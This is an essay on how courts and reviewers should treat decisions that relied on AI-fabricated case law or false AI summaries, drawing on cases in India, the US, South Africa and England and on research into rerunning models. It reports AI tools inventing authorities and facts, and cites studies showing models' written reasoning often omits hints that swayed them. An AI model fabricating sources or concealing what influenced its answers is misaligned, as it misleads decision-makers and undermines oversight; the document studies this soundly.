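| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* | The citation does not exist |

The bank told the Court that its lawyers had cited none of these and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appeal tribunal had then listed all six in its ruling without noticing anything wrong.

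The Supreme Court set aside both rulings. It declared that a decision relying on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result, and that even "an iota" of it is enough. The judges compared such material to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984.

The rule applies whatever an error's effect, but it covers only fake material used as court precedent. It doesn't cover a false walking distance in a benefit file or, read literally, invented agency guidance. Either could harm a claimant more than a fake case cited for a settled point.

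Singh might well have lost under the English approach. The appeal tribunal had relied on a clause in the guarantee itself that kept the guarantee in force if the company merged with another, and had recorded that nobody denied the debt or the default. The Supreme Court expressed no opinion on any of this and sent the bank's application back to the first tribunal, to decide within two weeks if possible. Conversely, if the Indian rule covered prosecutors, the CPS would have had to decide again whether to prosecute the boy, even if every principle in its record was correct.

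The two decision-makers had different jobs, which explains part of the disagreement. A prosecutor's decision leads to a trial, where a judge applies the law afresh. A tribunal's ruling settles the legal position of the people before it, at least until someone appeals, and later tribunals may rely on its reasoning.

### Other rulings on fabricated authorities

The same two judges had begun moving towards their rule four months earlier, in the Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). A trial judge in Andhra Pradesh had sent a lawyer to record the physical features of a disputed property. The defendants objected to the lawyer's report, and the trial judge rejected their objections by citing four judgments that did not exist. The state's High Court recognised the fakes as AI-generated, issued a caution, and upheld the order on its merits. *Use of AI-Generated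 Non-Existent Judgments Amounts to Judicial Misconduct* (Nidhi, 2026) reports that the High Court accepted that the judge had acted in good faith.

The Supreme Court's order of 27 February 2026 treats reliance on fake judgments as misconduct, not an ordinary error in decision-making. The Court barred the trial court from using the property report for the time being and asked the country's senior law officers and the Bar Council to respond. Verdictum (2026) gave the next hearing date as 10 March. The case appears to be still pending, and *Pooja* does not mention it, so the Supreme Court has neither approved nor formally reversed the High Court's decision to uphold the trial court's order.

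American courts have cancelled rulings over fake cases without announcing a general rule. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, a Georgia trial judge had signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. Georgia's Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing, and imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer, whose appeal brief cited more fake cases. The court didn't first work out whether genuine Georgia law supported the same result.

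Two federal judges withdrew their own rulings in July 2025. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations, and later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, withdrew an order that temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, attributed phrases to the law that do not appear in it, and relied on statements from four people who are not in the case file. Wingate said that a clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft that his chambers filed by mistake. He replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date and still cited a case that does not exist.

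Wingate then issued a longer-lasting injunction, and the state appealed. The appeal seems to be the closest an American appeal court has come to deciding whether a judge's AI fabrications can be harmless. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. That question concerns the citations' influence, and doubt about it counts against the order, much as it does under *Kotteakos*. In October 2026 the panel threw out the injunction and gave the case to a different judge.

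The ruling only weakly supports an automatic rule. The majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. Most of the fabrications were in the first restraining order, while the injunction had other reasons behind it, such as Wingate's view, quoted in Mississippi Free Press, that the law was "unconstitutionally vague". The third judge joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which ordered the result. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the court applied both of its usual tests for changing the judge and found each one met. Because the fabrications came with legal errors and an attempt to keep the original order out of public view, the panel did not have to decide what it would have done about fabrications alone.

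Two other cases have the same limitation. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports on an official at a labour dispute body who let six dismissed Post Office workers pursue their claims, although the company was under court-protected rescue. The judgment he called decisive did not exist, and its reference number belonged to a case about spousal visas. A Labour Court judge described the official's ruling as a "nullity" and halted the workers' hearing until the rescue ends. But the law did bar the claims, so the fake judgment supported a wrong proposition, and an ordinary test of effect would have led to the same order.

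A parole board in Tasmania banned Susan Neill-Fraser, who was convicted of murder, from publicly claiming to be innocent. Her lawyers found that the precedents in the board's internal justification did not exist (SmarterArticles, *Fake Case Law, Real Gag*, 2026). The board lifted the ban in August 2026 (Pulse Tasmania, *Parole board lifts media gag order on convicted murderer Susan Neill-Fraser*), and in September the court declared the conditions invalid after the state conceded the case. The state accepted that the board had relied on fake authorities, but also that it had treated her unfairly and that the conditions were unclear and unreasonable. Any of those other faults could have been enough to invalidate the conditions, and nobody argued over whether the fake authorities alone would have been.

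The judge in a second South African case rejected the argument that succeeded in *LYC*. The chairperson of a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees had cited several authorities that the Labour Court could not verify. Moyo (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* that the municipality argued the legal principles in the ruling were still sound. The judge wrote that "the ruling cannot stand" if an AI assistant had produced the citations. She paused the hearing pending a full review of the rulings, partly because the employees would otherwise have had to keep appearing before a chairperson whose thinking was in doubt. The English judges did not have this concern, because the prosecutor would not be deciding the boy's guilt.

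### Arguments for automatic cancellation

The simplest argument for cancelling the decision is deterrence. An official can usually find out in minutes whether a case exists, but has less reason to look if the office can later defend the result on other grounds. Justice Souter made a similar point about incentives in *Sanders*. But cancelling a decision mostly punishes people other than the official. In *Pooja*, the bank lost an order it had held for nearly two years because of research for which tribunal members, not the bank, were responsible. The Court directed no penalty at those members.

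There is also little evidence on how decision-makers respond to such a rule. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, knew of two or three British incidents in February 2025 and had collected 100 by October 2026, some of them only suspected. Publicity and judicial warnings did not stop these incidents. But 64% involved people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of how judges and officials would behave if a fabrication could cancel their decisions.

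A second argument is about trust. In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), Judge Opperman wrote that an essential quality of law is "its verifiability", because other people must be able to find and check it. A losing party who looks up the authorities and finds nothing has good reason to doubt the whole ruling, even if a higher court explains that the result was correct. This matters most for published judgments that others will rely on. For an ordinary benefit refusal, a corrected letter with genuine reasons may restore trust just as well as a fresh decision.

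A strict rule also reduces the work of checking, though it requires a complete rehearing. The *FJL* judgment lists a dozen faulty references in a single ruling by an acting judge. The father's lawyers found them, a senior law librarian confirmed them, and a court researcher checked them again. Some were real cases with the wrong reference, others were real cases with text from elsewhere attached, and one, cited in five paragraphs, did not exist. To judge the effect of each, someone would then have to find the real rule and rework the reasoning that depended on it. Automatic cancellation avoids this work and returns the case to the body that made the errors, but the rehearing may take far longer than tracing a dozen references.

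The most serious argument is that fabricated reasons cast doubt on whether anybody thought about the case. *R v J* does not exist, so whoever cited it had not read it. Opperman would have found a breach of the constitutional right to a court hearing if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". This resembles the American rule on biased judges, because the person affected has a right to a certain kind of decision-maker as well as to a correct answer.

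But an unread citation is weak evidence that a machine made the decision. A judge may reach a view from the evidence and add authorities afterwards, and long before AI, lawyers were copying references they had not read. The Indian rule also treats alike three errors that differ in seriousness. One fake case at the end of ten pages of careful findings suggests a lapse in checking. Six faulty authorities where a tribunal explains its view of the law are much more worrying, and an order in which some of the parties and evidence are made up is worse still.

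### Arguments against it

Delay is the obvious drawback, and it often harms someone who did nothing wrong. *FJL* is the clearest example. A divorced father had stopped paying his two children's private school fees and wanted to move them to a cheaper school. The acting judge ordered that the children stay at their school while the father tried to appeal. If the higher court had simply cancelled that order because of its fake authority, the children might have had to move partway through the year to a school that would have taught them in Afrikaans, a language in which they had never had lessons. Their mother's lawyers had supplied none of the faulty references.

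Cancelling a decision can also change people's legal position before anyone has decided who is right. When the American appeal court threw out Wingate's injunction, Mississippi could enforce its law again, although the court had not decided whether the law was constitutional. The teachers and students who brought the case lost their protection because of errors in the judge's chambers and in his legal analysis.

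A rehearing may produce the same result as the cancelled decision. If the probability of a different result is *p*, it takes on average 1/*p* rehearings to change one outcome, which is five when *p* is 20% and a hundred when *p* is 1%. An automatic rule sets no minimum for *p*, so it requires a rehearing even where a fake case supported a rule that nobody disputes. Supporters can fairly answer that a rehearing also gives the person affected a genuine decision, even if the outcome stays the same. Whether that is worth a hundred hearings depends heavily on what the decision was about, but an automatic rule applies whatever the subject.

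An automatic rule could also reward the person who introduced the fake. If a losing party's brief contained an invented case and the judge repeated it, the loser could have the ruling cancelled because of their own fabrication. This risk is real, given how many of the fakes in Lee's collection came from the parties. American law generally stops people from complaining about an error they invited, and the English test in *E* has a similar condition. An automatic rule needs the same exception, which would not have affected *Shahid*, where the winning side's lawyer was apparently responsible.

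If any fake material, however little, makes a ruling void, anyone who has lost a case since AI tools became common has a reason to search the judgment for a bad citation, perhaps years after other people have relied on it. A sensible limit, based on *Weaver*, could be to apply the strict rule to people who object promptly and require those who wait to show harm. The time for objecting should run from when the person could first have discovered the fake, because many people see only the decision letter and not the AI text behind it.

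### Letting the decision stand and punishing the conduct

A court can keep an order in place and deal separately with the person who wrote it. In *FJL* all three judges upheld the school order, but for different reasons. Two thought it was correct and declined to discuss AI. Opperman thought the father was entitled to have real law applied to his case, so she set the acting judge's reasoning aside, decided the question afresh, and reached the same result. She then referred the acting judge to the body that regulates lawyers. The judges did not have to reject the Indian rule to uphold the order, because both sides had agreed that the order was not void.

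Opperman's method answers the objection about genuine thought without making anyone wait. The father got a reasoned decision from a judge who had read the cases, and the children stayed at school. The method works only when the reviewer has a complete file and the power to decide the matter. A court that reviewed a discretionary decision this way would be taking over the official's job, which was the error in *Hippolyte*.

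The compromise also works only if the punishment happens. Rose notes that the *LYC* judges indicated no action over the invented case, and the American appeal court imposed no sanction on Wingate beyond taking the case away. If a decision stands and nobody faces consequences, the official has no more reason to check next time than before.

Sanctions are easier to impose on lawyers. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance case, a retired judge handling a dispute over documents read a brief and was, in his words, "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by its authorities. He looked them up and found that some did not exist. He had come close to citing them in an order. He made the law firms pay about $31,000 and denied their request for the documents, so the sanctions affected their client too.

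Sanctioning judges would be more practical if they had to disclose their use of AI, because it is often impossible to prove how a fabrication got into a ruling. Opperman, for example, made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* cites press reports of a draft South African policy that would require judges to disclose any material contribution from generative AI and name the tool. A reviewing court could then test the judge's account of how AI was used.

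Striking out everything fabricated and reading what is left works better than a single automatic rule or a simple test of outcome, neither of which handles all these cases well. If the remaining text still explains why the decision-maker reached the result, a person probably did decide, and the reviewer can apply whichever ordinary test of effect fits the case. If the remaining text doesn't explain the result, the reviewer should set the decision aside without considering whether a new one would come out the same way. This follows the logic of structural error, since a reviewer can't weigh a fabrication against the rest of the reasoning when there is hardly any other reasoning.

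Wingate's first order fails this test because so many of its parties, quotations and witnesses were false. The Post Office ruling probably fails too, since its author treated the fake judgment as decisive. The *LYC* record passes if its principles explain the decision without the case name. The tribunal rulings in *Pooja* are closer cases. The first tribunal relied on the six authorities throughout its legal reasoning. The appeal tribunal also relied on the wording of the guarantee, so its ruling might have stood without them.

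In the benefit claim, the officer's refusal is based on a points score, and removing the invented guidance doesn't change that score or its explanation, so the fabrication would not automatically cancel the refusal. If the officer had instead used their discretion and given the invented guidance as the only reason, the agency should make the decision again at its own expense, and pay the claimant in the meantime if the delay would leave them without income.

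## Tracing whether the error reached the decision

Before arguing over whether a decision would have come out differently, a reviewer should check that the error got anywhere near it. A judge can't be swayed by an invented case that a lawyer deleted from an early draft. Most of this work consists of comparing dates and file versions, and four questions cover most of it:

1. Did the version the decision-maker received contain the false statement?
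2. Did the decision-maker read it?
3. Did it bear on a criterion that the decision turned on?
4. Was it still uncorrected when the decision took effect?

A "no" to any of these questions usually ends the inquiry into that decision. In the invented benefit claim, the reviewer can set aside the wrong employer's name because no points depend on it. The reviewer keeps investigating the false walking distance if the officer copied "250 metres" onto the score sheet and the refusal went out unchanged. The officer couldn't have read the missing note on night-time care, so the reviewer asks instead whether the officer found that fact somewhere else, such as in the full file.

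An error in a summary can affect a decision even if the decision-maker never opens the summary. A colleague may read it and repeat the false figure to the decision-maker in a meeting, or the error may have kept other evidence, such as a mobility assessment, out of the file.

### Which records to look for

| Question | Records that help answer it | What to assume if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
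| Received? | The saved AI output, with its prompt, model version and time; later drafts and edits; the document as sent | Received, if the statement appears in an earlier draft and no one can show its removal |
| Read? | Access logs, margin notes, meeting recordings, wording copied into the decision | Read, if the document was short and the decision-maker had a duty to read it; otherwise unknown |
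| Relevant? | The rules or score sheet, and the written reasons | Relevant, if the rules make that fact count |
| Uncorrected? | Time-stamped corrections, emails, letters withdrawing the statement | Uncorrected |

The prompt and the source documents help show whether the AI system invented a statement or copied somebody else's mistake. The saved output is still needed, because the same prompt may produce different text next time and the supplier may have changed the model. The edit history shows whether a person added or removed the statement.

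A missing record leaves a question unanswered, which is not the same as a "no". The assumptions in the table suit an organisation that should have kept the records. If nobody is at fault for the missing record, the reviewer should mark the answer as unknown and apply whichever test of effect is relevant.

### Two invented cases in an extradition appeal

Mr Justice Sweeting (2026), in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, dismissed appeals by two people wanted by Romania to serve prison sentences. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which opposed the appeals, had cited two cases that do not exist. According to Law Gazette, a junior barrister repeated both citations in another document, but the CPS side did not rely on them in its skeleton argument, the written outline a court uses at the hearing.

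The judge found that the errors came to light before the hearing and "therefore had no impact on argument or the court's judgment", as Rose reports. This is the judge's own account of what influenced him, but the documents support it, because the fakes no longer appeared in the main written argument. The appeals were also decided on a different issue. Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* explains that the dispute was over how to apply a four-month minimum sentence when a single prison term covers several offences, and that the judge followed a real House of Lords decision on the point.

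An earlier decision in the same case has to be checked separately. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that the fake cases were already before the court at the permission stage, when a judge considers whether an appeal should go ahead, and that nobody spotted them. The fake cases came from the side opposing the appeals, but the appellants still got their hearing, whatever effect those cases had on the permission decision.

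The CPS's explanation is about fault. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS told the judge AI may have been the immediate source, but that "the operative cause was human error". The CPS's letter accepting that the citations were wrong is dated 3 March 2026, three weeks after the hearing. A reviewer who took that as the date of discovery would wrongly conclude that the fake citations were still part of the CPS's argument when the judge heard the case.

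In the CPS's later case, about the boy accused of rape, the invented authority was in the record of the decision itself, so tracing could not have settled that case in the same way.

### What the asylum pilot measured

In the Home Office pilot of AI interview summaries, specialists removed 9% of the summaries and staff handled those cases in the usual way, so errors in those summaries did not reach the decisions. The evaluation provides much weaker evidence about any errors the specialists missed.

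The evaluation gives no error count for the summaries that went through, but it reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in them. This is probably about six people, since the evaluators analysed 26 survey responses from a test group of 60. Half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025), which cites the news outlet Context. This more worrying figure does not appear in the published evaluation. Even so, it would cover only mistakes that caseworkers noticed, and they can check those against the transcript. Unnoticed errors are the most likely to change a decision, and they can't be counted by surveying users.

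The evaluators also did not report what the caseworkers read. Caseworkers with summaries got through the transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies a drop from roughly 72 minutes to 49. They saved that time on reading the transcript, the one document that would expose a false summary. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so checking a statement meant searching for it.

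The evaluators had a sample of decisions put through the department's usual quality check, and none of the failures had a recorded cause connected with the tool. But the check tests whether a decision meets the required standard, and in a borderline case about whether to believe someone's story, both a grant and a refusal might pass. An error could therefore change the outcome without changing the score. Comparing overall outcomes can also miss errors, because those that turn grants into refusals can cancel out those that do the opposite. The evaluators found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and said their numbers were too small to test every other characteristic. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a campaign paper, adds that nobody outside the department knows how the faulty 9% were spread across nationalities, languages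 or complex cases.

The remaining evidence is the caseworkers' own denial of any influence. The 11 interviewed also felt that a summary could not have influenced a decision, because the tool replaces no stage of the process. That reason describes how the tool is meant to work. Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, similarly assured Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim. Both statements may be true even if a caseworker reads a transcript with the summary's version of events already in mind.

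Applicants are best placed to notice false statements about their own lives. But according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, applicants do not see the AI output. The lawyers who wrote the opinion also believe that applicants do not learn that the Home Office will use AI.

### The football match that never happened

In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a council-run panel that advises on safety at large events, decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. A written police report to the group referred to a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place, an error produced by Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

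Two inquiries reconstructed what happened. One is reported in an interim letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, and the other in the parliamentary Home Affairs Committee's report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). A letter to the Committee from Guildford (2026), then the force's Chief Constable, supplies several of the dates. In British policing, a "gold" commander sets the strategy for an operation and a "silver" commander draws up the plan.

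| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the false match to the silver commander, who notes it in the plan |
| 17 September | The manager includes it in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
| 1 October | Police hold a video call with Dutch commanders about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam |
| 10 October | The gold commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
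| 16 October | Police brief the group orally, without the false match, and it decides on the ban |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, with a written police report that includes the false match |

The invented match wasn't in the briefing of 16 October, so it could have influenced that decision only through the police commanders. The dates suggest that it didn't lead them to recommend a ban, though Cooke assumes that both had the report's inaccuracies in mind when they did so. The commanders had the false information from early September and kept planning for away fans to attend. They changed their position after the call with the Dutch police and after reading official Dutch reports. The sentence Cooke quotes from the police report also mentions only a fixture and no trouble at it, so it would have added little to a case for a ban.

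Other AI errors are harder to dismiss. The Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. It says the letter of 10 October included material from an AI search and lists doubtful claims from the letter, including that "people were thrown into the river". Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, went into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The letter's claims reached the group's chair six days before the ban, and they concerned the force's view of events in Amsterdam, which the Committee calls the "tipping point".

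Neither inquiry gives the date of the Copilot search about Amsterdam or identifies every claim it produced. The letter's errors may not all have come from AI. One doubtful figure, 2,000 Dutch officers deployed, matches the force's own record of what the Dutch commanders said, although the commanders themselves put the number at 1,200. The oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, but it is unclear how far the letter had already shaped anyone's opinion.

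By 24 October ministers had objected publicly, and the chair wanted "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". This time the group received a report containing the false match, one of at least eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists, and kept the ban in place. The IOPC, the police watchdog, said in August 2026 that this report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That fits the decision to keep the ban better than the original decision eight days earlier. The watchdog is still investigating five people and has so far published only allegations.

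Those eight days allow a rough comparison, because the same group considered the same question first without the invented match and then with it, and reached the same answer. The comparison is imperfect because the group had already announced a controversial ban and had reasons to stick to it. Still, the comparison and the force's planning in September together make it unlikely that the ban depended on the match.

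The exaggerated account of Amsterdam, by contrast, very likely played a material part in the recommendation. Both inquiries concluded that confirmation bias affected the force's assessment of Maccabi's supporters. It is unknown how much of the account AI was responsible for. The force also had intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves", and it wanted to avoid a repeat of disorder by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. The Committee could not rule out political pressure either. Hobbs (2026), in *Viewpoint*, argued that the ban was harsh but justifiable despite the errors. He may be right, but whether the ban was justifiable is a separate question from what persuaded the people who decided.

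Much of this doubt comes from poor records. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police typed his handwritten notes into an email on 9 October, when the force already favoured a ban, and did not keep the originals. Cooke could not establish what the Dutch police had said, and the force should not get the benefit of the doubt on that point.

The force did not have a reliable record that anyone had used AI. Guildford told MPs in December and again in January that the false match had not come from AI, and learned on 9 January that it had. The inspectorate's final report recommends that members of safety groups declare any use of AI and that a person always verify its output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

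### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Without good records, a reviewer is likely to rely on the decision-maker's stated reasons, which in Birmingham were misleading. The recording of the 16 October meeting shows that the group weighed several risks, including protests. Afterwards the silver commander told officers in a video that the decisions were "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans". Anyone relying on the video would overestimate how much the ban depended on claims about the fans, true or false. Cooke attributed the mismatch to carelessness. The written report of 24 October is also weak evidence of why the group imposed the ban, because the group asked for it after deciding. The Committee concluded that "evidence was selected partially in order to justify the ban".

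A more common worry is that stated reasons leave out an influence. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using AI models that write out their reasoning before answering. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the written reasoning disclosed using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

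Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may score differently. The hints were also easy to use without any reasoning, whereas a model that has to work through a false figure step by step is more likely to leave a trace of it. But the experiment does show how little a reviewer can infer from silence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a false statement influenced a model's decision, that an influenced model mentions the statement 25% of the time, and that an uninfluenced one never does. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the chance of influence becomes

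(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

The lack of a mention has lowered the probability only from 50% to 43%. An explicit mention is far more informative, though a model can mention a statement without depending on it.

People can also misreport what influenced their decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. The shoppers were presumably sincere. The asylum caseworkers who said that summaries had not influenced them may have been sincere too, but their answers are weak evidence that the summaries had no influence.

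Written reasons in AI-assisted work are also flawed as evidence because the AI may have written them. If a tool drafts the refusal letter in the benefit claim from the same faulty summary, the letter will include the false figure of 250 metres even if the officer scored the claim from the medical records and the error never affected the score.

This makes the evidence that English courts ask for under section 31(2A) less reliable than it seems. A witness statement from the official is often the only direct account of how the decision was made, but the official writes it after the challenge has begun, knowing which answer would save the decision. It deserves weight when a record from the time supports it, such as a score sheet completed from the medical records before anyone opened the AI summary.

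## Correcting the error and making the decision again

Once tracing shows that an error reached a decision, a reviewer can correct the error and make the decision again. American judges do this when police lie to get a search warrant. To search a home, officers normally give a judge a sworn statement, or affidavit, that must show probable cause, roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to set false material in the affidavit "to one side" and check whether the rest still shows probable cause. If it does, the warrant stands; otherwise, the judge voids it and excludes the evidence found in the search.

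According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the defendant must also prove that the officer included the false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The rule would not usually cover an officer who honestly copied a mistake from an AI summary. But that requirement concerns the officer's fault, and the method of correcting the text works equally well for honest mistakes.

When an affidavit omits a fact, lower courts add it and read the affidavit again, because striking out text can't repair an omission. In *United States v. Howard* (2024), a federal judge in Montana applied a test that requires the defendant to show that the affidavit would have been insufficient "had there been no omission". The Court of Appeals of Wisconsin (2025) has judges reassess probable cause after the information is "corrected or included", which covers both kinds of error. Police1, a news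 site for police officers, describes a murder case in which a detective's affidavit left out evidence that the killings happened about seven hours after the suspect, Sylvester, left the house. After adding the omitted facts, the court found that the affidavit did not show "even arguable probable cause".

The reviewer has to establish that there was an error before correcting it. Calabrese (2025), writing for an Ohio appeals court, sent a case back because the trial judge had excluded evidence without ruling on whether the affidavit contained false statements or omissions.

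Correcting the text also hides the fact that somebody got it wrong. In a *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a defendant named Hecke asked the Supreme Court to decide whether and how *Franks* applies to omissions, and whether an omission can damage an officer's credibility so badly that a hearing is necessary even if the corrected affidavit would show probable cause. AI summaries raise the same problem, because an officer who knew that a summary cited invented guidance might have distrusted the rest of it. A reviewer who deletes the citation will not detect that effect. To detect it, the reviewer would have to test a version that keeps the citation and labels it as false.

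*Franks* tests whether the remaining text is good enough, not what the first judge would have done with it. For a discretionary decision, the reviewer needs to know what the decision-maker would have chosen without the error. If the decision-maker is an AI model, the reviewer can often find out by correcting the error and running the model again.

### Running the model again

The procedure has five steps:

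1. Freeze the model version, its instructions and settings, and every document or search result it received.
2. Edit the error and leave everything else in the input alone, including any other errors.
3. Remove whatever the model wrote in reliance on the error, and have the model write it again.
4. Run the original and corrected versions many times each.
5. Compare how often each version leads to each outcome.

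The original model may no longer be available, because suppliers retire old versions. A reviewer can rerun the decision with a substitute, but the result then shows how the substitute behaves. *AttriBoT* (2024), which presents faster ways to estimate how a model uses its input, found that estimates from smaller stand-in models were less faithful to the original. The reviewer can test the substitute on a batch of old cases and see how often it reaches the decisions on file. If it often disagrees, the rerun is poor evidence about the original decision.

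A person should check any edit that a model writes. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models tried to make small changes to clinical cases that would alter the decision, and only 228 of their 900 attempts were valid. Most of the failed edits didn't alter the decision, which doesn't matter to someone correcting a known mistake. But 175 attempts changed too much of the case. A reviewer using one of these edits couldn't tell whether the correction or some other change had altered the outcome.

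If an AI tool wrote "recommendation: refuse" because of a false figure, correcting only the figure leaves a recommendation that carries the error into the rerun. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models maths problems with correct working followed by a wrong final answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, almost never gave the right answer. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter one about 1%. Large models may well ignore an outdated recommendation, but rewriting it is an easy precaution.

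Old reasoning can lead a model to repeat an error even when the reasoning never mentions the error's source. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to pick a wrong answer. For each question, they took reasoning the model had written after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. They then pasted growing portions of this reasoning under the same question with the hint removed. The more they pasted, the more often the model tended to choose the hinted answer.

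A single run of each version isn't enough, because a model's output is usually partly random. Macar and colleagues also ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, 100 times on each of a set of prompts about whether to interview a job applicant. On eight prompts picked because the answers varied, the answer was to interview the applicant 46% of the time on average. Many decisions will be more stable, but a reviewer can't know in advance which ones.

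Some systems avoid this randomness in the final step. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes one that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical statements, and a conventional program works out whether the patient qualifies. After someone corrects a statement, the program has to run only once more, although the language model may still have mistranslated the record.

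### A worked example: the hardship grant

Suppose a council uses a model to advise on hardship grants. An AI summary states that an applicant has no rent arrears, when she is three months behind. The model recommends refusal, and the council refuses. A reviewer later runs the model 100 times with the original summary and 100 times with the error corrected. The model recommends refusal in 82 runs with the false statement and in 31 with the true one.

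The difference is 0.82 − 0.31 = 0.51, or 51 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between repeats of the experiment, is

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.060.

The 95% interval is 0.51 ± 1.96 × 0.060, or about 39 to 63 points. With 10 runs of each version and the same proportions, it would be roughly 14 to 88 points. The interval covers only the randomness of the runs and not the reviewer's choice of wording, so it is worth spreading the runs over several phrasings of the true statement.

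The 51 points describe how the error changes the model's advice in general. The chance that this applicant's refusal depended on the error is a different quantity, the *probability of necessity*, which concerns only the runs that end in refusal when the false statement is present.

If every run that would refuse on the true statement would also refuse on the false one, then 31 of the 82 refusals would have happened anyway, and the other 51 (62%) depended on the error. If the two groups of refusals instead overlap as little as possible, 13 of every 100 runs would refuse either way, because 82 and 31 add up to 113. The other 69 of the 82 refusals (84%) would then have depended on the error.

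The probability of necessity is therefore between 62% and 84%, before allowing for sampling error. More runs would make the 82 and the 31 more precise, but they wouldn't close the gap between the two bounds, because no single run receives both versions. The error probably passes even the more-likely-than-not test, although sampling error could bring the lower bound down to about 49%. The same outcome is too improbable to count as "highly likely", the standard in section 31(2A).

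All these figures describe the model's advice. If an officer signed the refusal, the rerun doesn't show what that officer would have done with different advice. Finding that out would take experiments on people.

### Deleting the statement or replacing it

The reviewer in this example replaced the falsehood with the truth. The reviewer could instead make either of two other edits to answer different questions. The figures for those edits are also invented.

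| Version of the summary | Refusals in 100 runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| False: "no rent arrears" | 82 | What does the model advise with the error? |
| Statement deleted | 60 | Did the advice depend on the false statement? |
| Neutral: "the applicant pays rent monthly" | 61 | Did the content matter, or just having a sentence there? |
| True: "three months in arrears" | 31 | What would the model have advised if the summary had been right? |

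Deleting the false statement, which is the *Franks* method, lowers refusals by 22 points here, and supplying the truth lowers them by another 29. More than half of the total effect therefore comes from the absence of a true fact that would have helped the applicant, and a reviewer who only deleted the falsehood would miss this part of the effect.

A model might treat a gap in a standard form as a bad sign, so deleting the sentence could change the advice for a reason unrelated to arrears. We can check for this by comparing deletion with the neutral sentence, which leaves no gap. The results were nearly identical, so there is no sign of this side effect here.

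For most purposes, the true statement is the right replacement for the false one, because the but-for test compares the actual decision with one made on correct information. In the earlier benefit claim, deleting the false walking distance of 250 metres would leave the officer with no figure, and the claimant would still not get the 4 points due for the true distance. Deletion makes more sense for an invented source with no real equivalent.

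### Finding which statements mattered

A reviewer who doesn't know which statement to test can delete each one in turn. With 40 statements and 100 runs of each version, including the original, this takes 4,100 runs.

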